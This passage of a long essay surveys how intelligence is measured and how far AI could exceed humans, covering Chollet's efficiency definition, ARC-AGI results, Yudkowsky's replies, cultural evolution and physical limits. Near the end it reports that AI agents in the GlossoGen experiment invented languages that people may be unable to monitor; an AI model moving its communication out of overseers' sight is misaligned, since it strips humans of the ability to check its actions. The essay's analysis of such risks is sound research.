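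The scope of a measurement is the set of tasks that count. Chollet thinks a universal scope is a mistake, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but no amount of fitness would help anyone on the surface of Venus. He thinks minds are just as specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. He therefore wants to test machines on tasks that people can do and care about.

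Priors are whatever a learner knows or assumes before it starts a task. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner with no assumptions could learn nothing from data, so Chollet regards human priors as the source of people's ability to learn quickly. He measures priors as the share of the shortest good solution that the learner already contains at the start, so irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing.

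Experience is the amount of relevant new information that practice offers the learner, again measured as a share of the solution's length. If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow one needs another ninety, the extra ninety count as experience only for the slow learner.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the learner cannot get from its starting knowledge or from the shortest program that handles all the practice cases. Suppose the task is to label points on a line, and the practice cases are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and the correct label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Preparing for uncertain future cases therefore takes a longer program than the practice cases alone require.

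For a learner that has to reach a set level of skill, Chollet combines these quantities as follows:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

where:

- $T$ is a task, and Avg is the average over all the tasks in the scope.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching it.
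- $C$ is a course of practice that brings the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. Courses that fail add nothing.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, $P_T$ is the learner's priors and $E_{T,C}$ is its experience.

Every length in the formula is the length of the shortest program on some fixed computer. So, as with Legg and Hutter's score, nobody can calculate the result exactly, and it depends on which computer one picks.

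### Why bought skill does not count

Suppose three learners reach the same skill at a task whose shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 200 relevant bits and takes in 300 more during practice. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.4, its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second starts with the same 200 bits but learns so slowly that it must be given 1,800 more during practice, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. The third has the entire solution built in, which leaves it nothing to generalise, so its ratio is zero.

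Unlimited training data has much the same effect as a built-in solution. If practice covers every kind of situation in the test, the shortest program that handles the practice cases will also handle the test, so the generalisation difficulty falls to zero, while the experience in the denominator grows. Chollet says that developers can "buy" any level of skill this way without making the system any better at handling new situations. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't adjust for built-in knowledge or experience, so an agent with all the right answers built in would score near the top.

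The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Chen points out that children learn better than adults in many studies, so Chollet's definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chen also imagines one student who learns quickly up to the 90 percent mark and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but overtakes the first from there. Chollet's definition can rank the two because it uses a fixed skill level, but the ranking depends on where he sets that level. Chen is wrong, however, to describe the definition as assuming unlimited data, because Chollet designed it to give no credit for unlimited data.

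Chollet can accept most of this, because he offered the definition as a useful guide for research and never claimed that it was the only correct one. The definition is harder to apply to forecasts of superintelligence, which are about what a system can do, however it acquired the skill. A machine that outperformed every chemist after reading a million times as much chemistry as any of them would score poorly on Chollet's measure but still be superhuman at chemistry. The measure matters most where training data run out, since only an efficient learner can make progress there.

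### Bacteria and the adaptation view

An efficiency definition has a clear advantage over a plain appeal to adaptation, since bacteria adapt too and few people would call them intelligent. Even so, according to Chen, 56 percent of researchers and engineers in a 2018 survey agreed with Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation, more than agreed with any of the eight alternatives. Chen argues that requiring success in varied environments doesn't solve this problem, because some viruses infect several species and tardigrades survive both freezing and enormous pressure. Migrating birds cope with a changing environment partly by instinct.

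Chollet's definition counts an inherited ability as a prior. A tardigrade that survives freezing because of its inherited chemistry gets no credit, because it has learned nothing. Similarly, a population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug over many generations, though each bacterium may have learned nothing. Wang also excludes such cases, by requiring a system to adapt through its own experience. Chollet's definition also allows for degrees of intelligence, so a microbe that adjusts its behaviour slightly after exposure to a chemical would get a very low score, which seems about right. Chollet could also exclude microbes by giving their tasks no value, but that would only show that people don't care about those tasks.

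The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett keeps adaptation as the definition of intelligence but puts much less weight on cells. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) argues that living things adapt better than present-day AI because their cells and tissues adapt along with the whole organism, while an AI system's hardware stays fixed. His earlier paper, *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, criticises theories such as AIXI for treating a mind as software separate from the world. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett describes the mind as part of its environment and intelligence as the ability to generalise, identify causes and adapt.

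Bennett also has a theory of how to generalise well. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, meaning the one that rules out the least, even if a shorter one is available. In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. This fits Chollet's example of the points on a line, where a very short rule failed. However, Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which may not be true in the real world.

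Bennett uses this theory to derive upper bounds on intelligent behaviour, and concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. But the existence of these bounds does not imply that people are near them, and Chollet's more famous argument about limits does not show this either.

### The optimality bound

In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion, Chollet applied his definition to superintelligence. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He said it was a misconception that intelligence can increase forever, like height. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less once the ball is almost a sphere. He thought smart individuals were close to the bound but had not reached it.

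For example, a learner might have to find which of 1,024 equally likely answers is correct by asking yes-or-no questions. The best possible question eliminates half of the remaining answers, and halving 1,024 ten times leaves one, so no strategy can average fewer than ten questions. A learner that averages 12.5 is 80 percent as efficient as the best possible learner (10 / 12.5). Its successors can save at most 2.5 questions on average, however intelligent they are.

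The arithmetic is correct, but the 80 percent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for people. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that there was no a priori reason to think human efficiency was an upper limit.

The bound also depends on what the learner already knows. A learner whose earlier work has narrowed the 1,024 answers down to 32 needs only five questions instead of ten. It finishes in half the time without beating the bound, because its problem is easier. A civilisation or a machine that keeps accumulating knowledge can therefore keep improving at solving problems while its conversion ratio stays the same.

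Alex Towell makes a narrower objection in a personal blog essay, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on problems like those their ancestors faced, which a person can break into a few parts and simplify, but denies that they are close on problems where hundreds of variables interact at once. If this is right, people are close to the bound only on the kinds of problems that evolution selected for.

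### What a bounded ratio leaves unbounded

Even if people were at 80 percent of the bound on everything, machines could still far surpass them. Suppose the learner in the guessing game asks one question a second and finishes in 12.5 seconds. A machine at the bound that asks a thousand questions a second finishes in a hundredth of a second. It is 1,250 times as fast, with a factor of 1,000 coming from speed and only 1.25 from better use of information. A hundred copies of the machine would solve 125,000 times as many problems as the person in the same period. The gain would be smaller if each question were a laboratory experiment that takes a week, but that delay is separate from the optimality bound.

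Chollet anticipated part of this objection. He listed faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall as advantages machines would have besides intelligence, and answered that people can mostly get the same things from external tools. He has a point, since anyone with a calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers, which his 2019 paper gave as an example of a task the human mind is badly suited to.

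The answer is weakest on speed and numbers. A calculator makes arithmetic faster, but its user still decides what to calculate at a human pace. Tools don't increase the number of people either. Smith observes on Noahpinion that the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, while a society can run more AI agents by building as many data centres as it is willing to pay for. Ord makes a similar point with an equation in which total AI labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency. That labour can grow explosively even if each AI worker becomes no more intelligent.

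Towell's objection is about working memory. A scientist can look up any of 500 variables in a notebook but can think about only a handful at a time, and so may miss a pattern that involves all 500. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which has to deal with interactions among all the parts of a protein to predict its structure. Biologists had notebooks and supercomputers for decades and could not solve this problem. This shows that a tool for storing information can't replace a system that can use all of it at once. It doesn't show that AlphaFold learns more efficiently than a biologist, because AlphaFold trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting. Chollet could attribute its skill to that data rather than to efficient learning, though biologists would find it just as useful.

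Smith doubts that groups of people can make up the difference, because they can share what they know only through conversation and writing. The glassmaker Zeiss makes mirrors that hardly any other company can match, and no single employee could explain how, because the technique consists of many small tricks spread among many workers. Smith suggests that AI could learn such tricks from sensors and recordings without being more intelligent than a person. There may also be what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated to put in a textbook but simple enough for a machine to exploit. Human language is the best evidence for them, since AI models became fluent after linguists had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules. Nobody yet knows whether economies or turbulent air also follow such laws.

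Chollet's answer also means something different when the external tool is an AI system. A person who hands a problem to a machine that does the learning, planning and solving gains ability the way an employer does by hiring an expert. The person may benefit greatly, but the machine still has the superhuman ability.

### ARC-AGI as a test of the ratio

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 definition. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with. Chollet wanted to give every test-taker similar priors and very little experience, so that differences in score would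 reflect differences in efficiency.

People find the puzzles manageable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition based on the test, two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the first version. Each puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

Machines first did well on these puzzles by using a great deal of computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 percent of 100 private puzzles from the first version for $2,680, or about $27 each. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation also tested o3 with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet's formula would not penalise this, because it counts only information, though he mentioned that other versions could include computing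 power, time, energy and risk. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score because the foundation has a broader idea of intelligence than the formula does, one that includes solving problems with few resources.

The second version was much harder for machines at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that o3 scored only 3 percent in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent, at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the 2026 competition and the winner scored 91.25 percent.

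ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, comes closest to measuring Chollet's ratio. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. An AI that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 gets 1 percent. The score for a level cannot exceed 100 percent, so an AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than the human.

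Every frontier model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook the new games for familiar ones from their training data, so prior knowledge sometimes made them worse at learning.

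Scores then rose quickly. The figures below come from Faisal, The Decoder, and two ARC Prize pages, *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
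|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the two setups raises the question of what counts as the learner. GPT-6.2 Astra gains almost 30 points when it can keep its reasoning, just as people taking the test can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. The foundation still thinks a future general AI should manage with notes alone. Under the 2019 definition, a model with notes and the same model with a better memory are different learners, so it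 makes little sense to ask how intelligent the model is by itself.

The table also shows why Chollet insists on a stated scope. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on the third version in the standard setup, although it had nearly mastered the second. As late as November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 percent on the second version and 2.55 percent on the third. Learning a rule from a few finished examples is evidently a different ability from learning one by exploration, and a system can be much better at one than the other.

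Cost and action efficiency also measure different things. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent cost about $19,000. The foundation paid its human testers $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought almost 1,500 human attempts. But more reasoning did not always cost more. In the standard setup, the model's most thorough mode scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000, while the mode with no extended reasoning scored 35.2 percent for almost $50,000.

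GPT-6 Astra used far fewer actions than people. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It does not call the model a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a fourth version that will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

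Taken at face value, the result counts against the claim that human learning is close to optimal. No learner could need only half as many questions as one already at 80 percent of the bound. If GPT-6 Astra needs only about half as many actions as the typical person, then the typical person reaches at most about half of the bound on these games, though the best human players may be much closer.

But the comparison assumes that the model and the human testers began with the same knowledge, and the test does not measure what a model knows beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than people are born with should not take a test of this kind. Frontier models have trained on enormous amounts of text, and *ARC Prize 2025* found that their reasoning performance was tied to how well their knowledge covered the subject. Human testers also bring more than core knowledge,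 since many have played video games. GPT-6 Astra may use information more efficiently than people do, or its prior knowledge may have left it with 32 possible answers at the start when people had 1,024.

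## How much of human intelligence lies in culture and surroundings

Much of what a person knows before starting a task comes from other people. Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", used the no-free-lunch theorem, but most of it argued, much like Simon, that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI also answered these arguments, almost passage by passage.

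### Chollet's arguments and Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet argued that a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body and an upbringing. He asked whether a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, since it is set up for hands that grasp and eyes that move with a head. He added that children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language or intelligence. He compared improving a mind without improving its surroundings to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

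Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience, but saw no reason why it must need a lot. People learn to fly aeroplanes, and with a control panel they could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot. The cases of wild children don't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture, because human babies have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that develops without them. The part of the brain that handles sight also fails to develop properly without light, yet it contains a great deal of inherited machinery for seeing.

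His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games, and nobody could rediscover all that alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best humans after three days of playing against itself. Go suits this method unusually well, because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play a huge number of games in a day. Chemistry and diplomacy offer no comparable way to practise. But the AI models of 2026 train on a large part of what people have written, so, unlike wild children, they don't have to start from nothing.

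Chollet also argued that surroundings limit what even an exceptional brain can do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, could not read and faced few intellectual challenges. Today, people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve its major problems. Chollet concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

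Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little to support this conclusion. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, and it can't have contained much machinery that other brains lack. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to have much effect. Machines don't face this restriction. Yudkowsky also asked why Chollet's reasoning would not prove that people can't walk on the Moon, given that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

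The chimpanzee comparison is a counterexample to the principle that the best members of a species mark the limit of what any mind can do. It is less clear what separates chimpanzees from astronauts, because Chollet's gifted person of 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as an astronaut and could not have reached the Moon either.

Chollet also argued that no single human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Billions of people, working over thousands of years with books, computers and mathematics, may eventually do it together. He expected that a superhuman AI, like a person, could contribute to the next AI but not build it alone.

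According to Yudkowsky, this assumes that no single agent can go much further on a problem than civilisation has gone with great effort, and chess programs had already disproved that. He also cited a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves through an online forum. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human brains combine badly because speech connects them so slowly. That seems right, but Kasparov had learned his chess from the same civilisation as his opponents, so the game is weak evidence of what a mind could do without one.

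Chollet even said that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but still have to wait for their computer experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. If Chollet is right, these researchers would progress at close to the normal speed.

Chollet's last argument was that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet its progress is roughly linear. He wrote that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He argued that as knowledge grows, researchers train for longer and specialise more narrowly, which cancels the gains from better tools.

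Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy also uses its own output to grow, and has grown exponentially. He largely conceded the claim about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy and the need for every new person to learn everything from scratch. The part about mathematics is now badly out of date, as the AI-written manuscripts of 2026 show.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak responded to Chollet on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, and mentioned William James Sidis, a prodigy who had a sad life. But he thought science had been accelerating, because physics leads to better computers and better computers help physicists. He also argued that simulating a population of average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up discovery.

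Barak expected progress to keep accelerating through better tools and better understanding, not through simulated people. He also thought there was a real chance that some technology would eventually destroy humanity. His position challenges both sides, because he accepted most of Chollet's view of where intelligence lies but rejected the conclusion that progress must be linear.

### Why human brains grew

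Human evolution is the best available evidence on how much brains and culture each contribute. According to *From fossils to mind*, average brain volume in the genus *Homo* rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today. The larger brain needs a lot of energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain uses 3 to 4 percent of the body's resting energy in most mammals, about 8 percent in monkeys and apes, 20 to 25 percent in adult humans, and roughly 87 percent in newborn babies.

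Yet the human brain seems to be an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that it follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains, and that its large number of neurons is enough to explain how much energy it uses.

A large brain is a burden to an animal, so it must bring some benefit. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of the brain that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns over the last few million years. If enlarging a primate brain had such an effect, he sees no reason why machines should stop at the size of a human brain.

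Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist, explains the same growth through cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this as a process, which anthropologists call a ratchet, in which people build on earlier innovations until they have skills that nobody could invent alone. One of Henrich's examples, in a profile by the research organisation CIFAR, is the Franklin expedition, in which 129 men died after ice trapped them off King William Island in the Arctic. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, who had lived in the region for centuries, but lacked their local knowledge.

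Henrich and three co-authors built a model of how culture could have enlarged the brain. In the simulation by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, 50 groups of 10 individuals start with small brains and no knowledge. Each individual can learn by itself or from others, but can't know more than its brain can hold. Larger brains reduce its chance of survival and useful knowledge raises it. Under some conditions a loop begins:

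1. Individuals learn from each other, and the group's stock of useful knowledge grows.
2. With more to learn, a larger brain becomes worth its cost.
3. Larger brains hold more and learn better, so the stock of knowledge grows again.

Muthukrishna and colleagues call this an "autocatalytic take-off", meaning that the process speeds itself up. It needs fairly special conditions, above all that individuals copy each other accurately. They also suggest that when brains stop growing, for instance because babies with larger heads would be too hard to deliver, knowledge can still increase through schooling and a division of labour in which nobody has to know everything.

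A simulation can show that this history is possible but not that it happened. *Through Time and Across Traits* lists several competing explanations of human evolution, including a richer diet that supplied enough energy for large brains and a decline in the size of prey that forced hunters to become cleverer. The cultural account has some independent support. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports that Henrich cites studies of traditional tools in Polynesia and Oceania as evidence that larger and better connected populations accumulate know-how faster. In laboratory experiments, people improve paper aeroplanes or baskets and pass them to the next participant. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes from such work that improvements accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk, and that people need not understand why a design works as long as they copy the successful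 ones.

Both accounts can therefore explain the large brain, but they differ on what it was for. Comparisons with other apes give more direct evidence on that question.

### Children and other apes

Young children should beat other apes at everything if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only at social tasks if humans are mainly specialists in learning from each other. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and using a stick to reach a reward. The social tasks included copying a solution and working out what a person was trying to do.

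On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results contradict the general-intelligence hypothesis.

The conclusion is too strong. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while a child of two and a half has most of its development ahead of it. If the brain's general abilities take longer to mature in humans, toddlers might tie with chimpanzees on physical tasks anyway. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* makes the opposite complaint, that such studies are unfair to apes, because the apes are in cages and the children are not, and because the two groups differ in age and preparation. Every participant in the 2007 study also had to read the behaviour of a human experimenter,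 which is surely easier for a human child.

In another experiment, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) studied the ratchet itself. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* describes how they built a three-stage puzzle box and gave it to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Each stage built on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

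| Species | Time with the box | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | none |

The children taught each other, copied each other and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching or gifts among the other animals. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received or used at least one of these kinds of help, which suggests that the help mattered. But every child worked in a group, so the experiment could not show whether a child could have got there alone. A later paper co-written by Dean, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, calls the case "not closed".

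More recent work has also narrowed the apparent gap between humans and apes. van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to discover for themselves. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers now largely agree that all great apes have cultures, and that the remaining debate is mainly about how these cultures differ from human ones.

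Social learning and individual intelligence may not be separate. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared zoo orangutans from two species and found that the more sociable species was also better at solving problems alone. A species that has more to learn from others may evolve a brain that is better at learning in general.

The cultural account better explains recent history. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology and other resources. Human intelligence has changed little for a very long time, so it can't be the main reason people can now fly to the Moon. But culture alone can't explain why chimpanzees have never done so. Kalan and Tennie note that growing up among humans tends to improve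 apes' social learning, yet no ape raised this way has learned engineering. Human brains must differ from chimpanzee brains in an important way, even if the difference is mostly a talent for learning from others.

This last possibility is not very reassuring for forecasting, because it would mean that a modest change in the brain started a process that eventually put one species far ahead of all the others.

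### Would AI get a similar jump?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans' jump in capability was a special case. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but very little of it passes to their offspring through genes. Culture let humans keep what earlier generations had learned, so they advanced far faster than evolution had allowed. In Pope's view, this was a one-time fix for an enormous waste of learning, and AI training has no comparable waste to fix.

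One weakness in his account of the past is that many animals already pass things on without genes, by teaching their young or, like beavers, leaving them a dam. It would be odd if no species before humans had found such a large advantage. His claim about AI is also open to doubt, since AI systems could share what they learn much more fully than people do.

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three forms, each with a counterpart in human evolution. The first, called genetic, improves the design of AI systems, including their code, training methods and chips. People can't redesign their own brains, but AI systems can rewrite code quickly, so this form could matter more for machines than it has for humans since the species began.

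Memetic self-improvement works through accumulated knowledge. An AI system produces proofs, software or notes, and later systems consult them or train on them instead of redoing the same thinking. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go in this way. Its design stayed fixed while it learned from games it played against itself.

The cooperative form relies on division of labour. Specialists get more done with the same resources, and the group can use the savings to grow and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook at hand.

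Chollet's essay argues against the first form, a mind that redesigns itself. But people went from stone tools to spacecraft almost entirely through the other two, with hardly any change to the brain. If he is right that most intelligence lies in civilisation, a civilisation of machines could become vastly more capable even if no individual machine became smarter than a person.

In Henrich's account, culture grows faster when populations are larger, transmission is more accurate and people are better connected. Machines could have all three advantages in abundance. An AI system can be copied in moments, and each copy keeps everything the original had learned. A person who studies until 25 and works until 65 spends more than a third of those 65 years catching up with what others already know, while a copied expert starts work at once. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to share experience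 so much faster than people can that their cultural evolution may eventually be much faster than ours.

Several things could still hold such a society back. A million copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, and human groups owe much of their success to their members' variety. Genewein and colleagues say groups of AI agents currently gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial. Models that train naively on their own output also tend to stop improving or get worse. This fits the paper aeroplane experiments, where culture accumulated because people copied successful designs and dropped the rest. A society of machines would need an equally reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and in many fields that means waiting for experiments.

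### The social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, base a forecast on the cultural view. They expect an intelligence explosion, but they think the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that several intelligence explosions have already happened, each through a new kind of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing and bureaucracy then produced systems more capable than anyone inside them. In ancient Sumer, for example, the scribes who kept the grain accounts did not understand how those accounts affected the wider economy. They predict that the next explosion will come from billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together.

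Their most surprising evidence is that when a single reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 works through a hard problem, its written reasoning often resembles a debate, with different points of view that question and correct each other. Nobody trained the models to do this, but it became more common when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. The models also became more accurate when researchers encouraged it.

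This finding supports the claim that good reasoning is a social process, but it also weakens the contrast between a society and a single mind. If one model can contain a debate, a single AI system could have many of the advantages of a group. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2017, writing that it matters little whether a machine consists of one agent or a hundred if it pursues its goals coherently as a whole. Evans and colleagues also say that people will remain involved. History gives some reason to expect this, since every earlier society consisted of people, but a society that includes AI systems would not consist only of people. They add that the intelligence explosion "is already here", which is true only in a looser sense than the usual one, because they do not measure whether the growth of AI capability is accelerating.

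Other researchers have started to test whether AI agents can build a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents based on language models in a simulated world. When the agents faced scarcity, had limited cognitive capacity and could leave objects for others to use, they set up institutions, wrote down norms and built on each other's work. Without all three conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing.

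In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented new languages and passed some on to newcomers. Only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker ones could learn it, much as van Leeuwen's chimpanzees learned a skill they had failed to discover. *GlossoGen* concludes that current language models have the basic ingredients of cumulative culture, and warns that people may be unable to monitor agents that talk in their own languages. Neither experiment tested whether such agents can accumulate better ways of building AI, which an intelligence explosion would require.

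## How far performance can rise above the human level

Even a society of machines that shared everything it learned could not exceed the best performance a task allows. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because any careful adult can already avoid losing, while multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head has a great deal. Headroom concerns results and is separate from Chollet's optimality bound, which limits how efficiently a learner can turn information into skill.

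### Limits from physics and computation

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would bind any superintelligence, including some from physics. No signal can travel faster than light. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute.

All of these are far above the human level. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and light is about three million times as fast. Landauer's minimum is

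$$E = k T \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature it comes to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain runs on some 20 watts, which at that price would pay for $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second, or about 80 billion for each of its 86 billion neurons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. One firing is not the same thing as one erased bit, and each neuron has thousands of connections, but allowing for both still leaves an enormous gap. Bremermann's limit, around $10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram, is even more remote.

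It is harder to judge how much computational complexity limits performance. For some problems, every known method takes exponentially more work as the problem grows, so speed alone helps very little. If each extra item on a list doubles the work, a machine a million times as fast as a person using the same method can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. But Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe only the worst case, and that an approximate answer may be good enough and take much less computation. Chess programs, for example, became superhuman without searching every line of play.

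People also don't know exactly where many of these limits are, and AI moved some of them in 2026. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a summary of that October's results, which include faster methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers. According to the summary, very few people would have predicted any improvement for whole numbers. Neither method is practical yet. AI has also confirmed a limit. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* describes how Claude settled the 1979 conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which states roughly that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute certain quantities that are easy to define.

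Missing data and chance are the limits most likely to be near the human level. A machine cannot read the result of a blood test that nobody has done, and it cannot predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. Time is also a limit, because an experiment on an organism or an economy has to run at that system's own pace if nobody can simulate it accurately enough. Unlike the speed of light, though, a shortage of data is a limit that people or machines can often remove.

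Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They admit that their list of limits is little help with concrete questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

### Chaos and the price of precision

A chaotic system may follow fixed rules, but any small error in measuring its present state grows until forecasts are worthless. Suppose the error doubles every two days. If it starts at $e_0$ and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches $e_{\max}$, the forecast lasts

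$$t = 2 \log_2 \frac{e_{\max}}{e_0} \text{ days}$$

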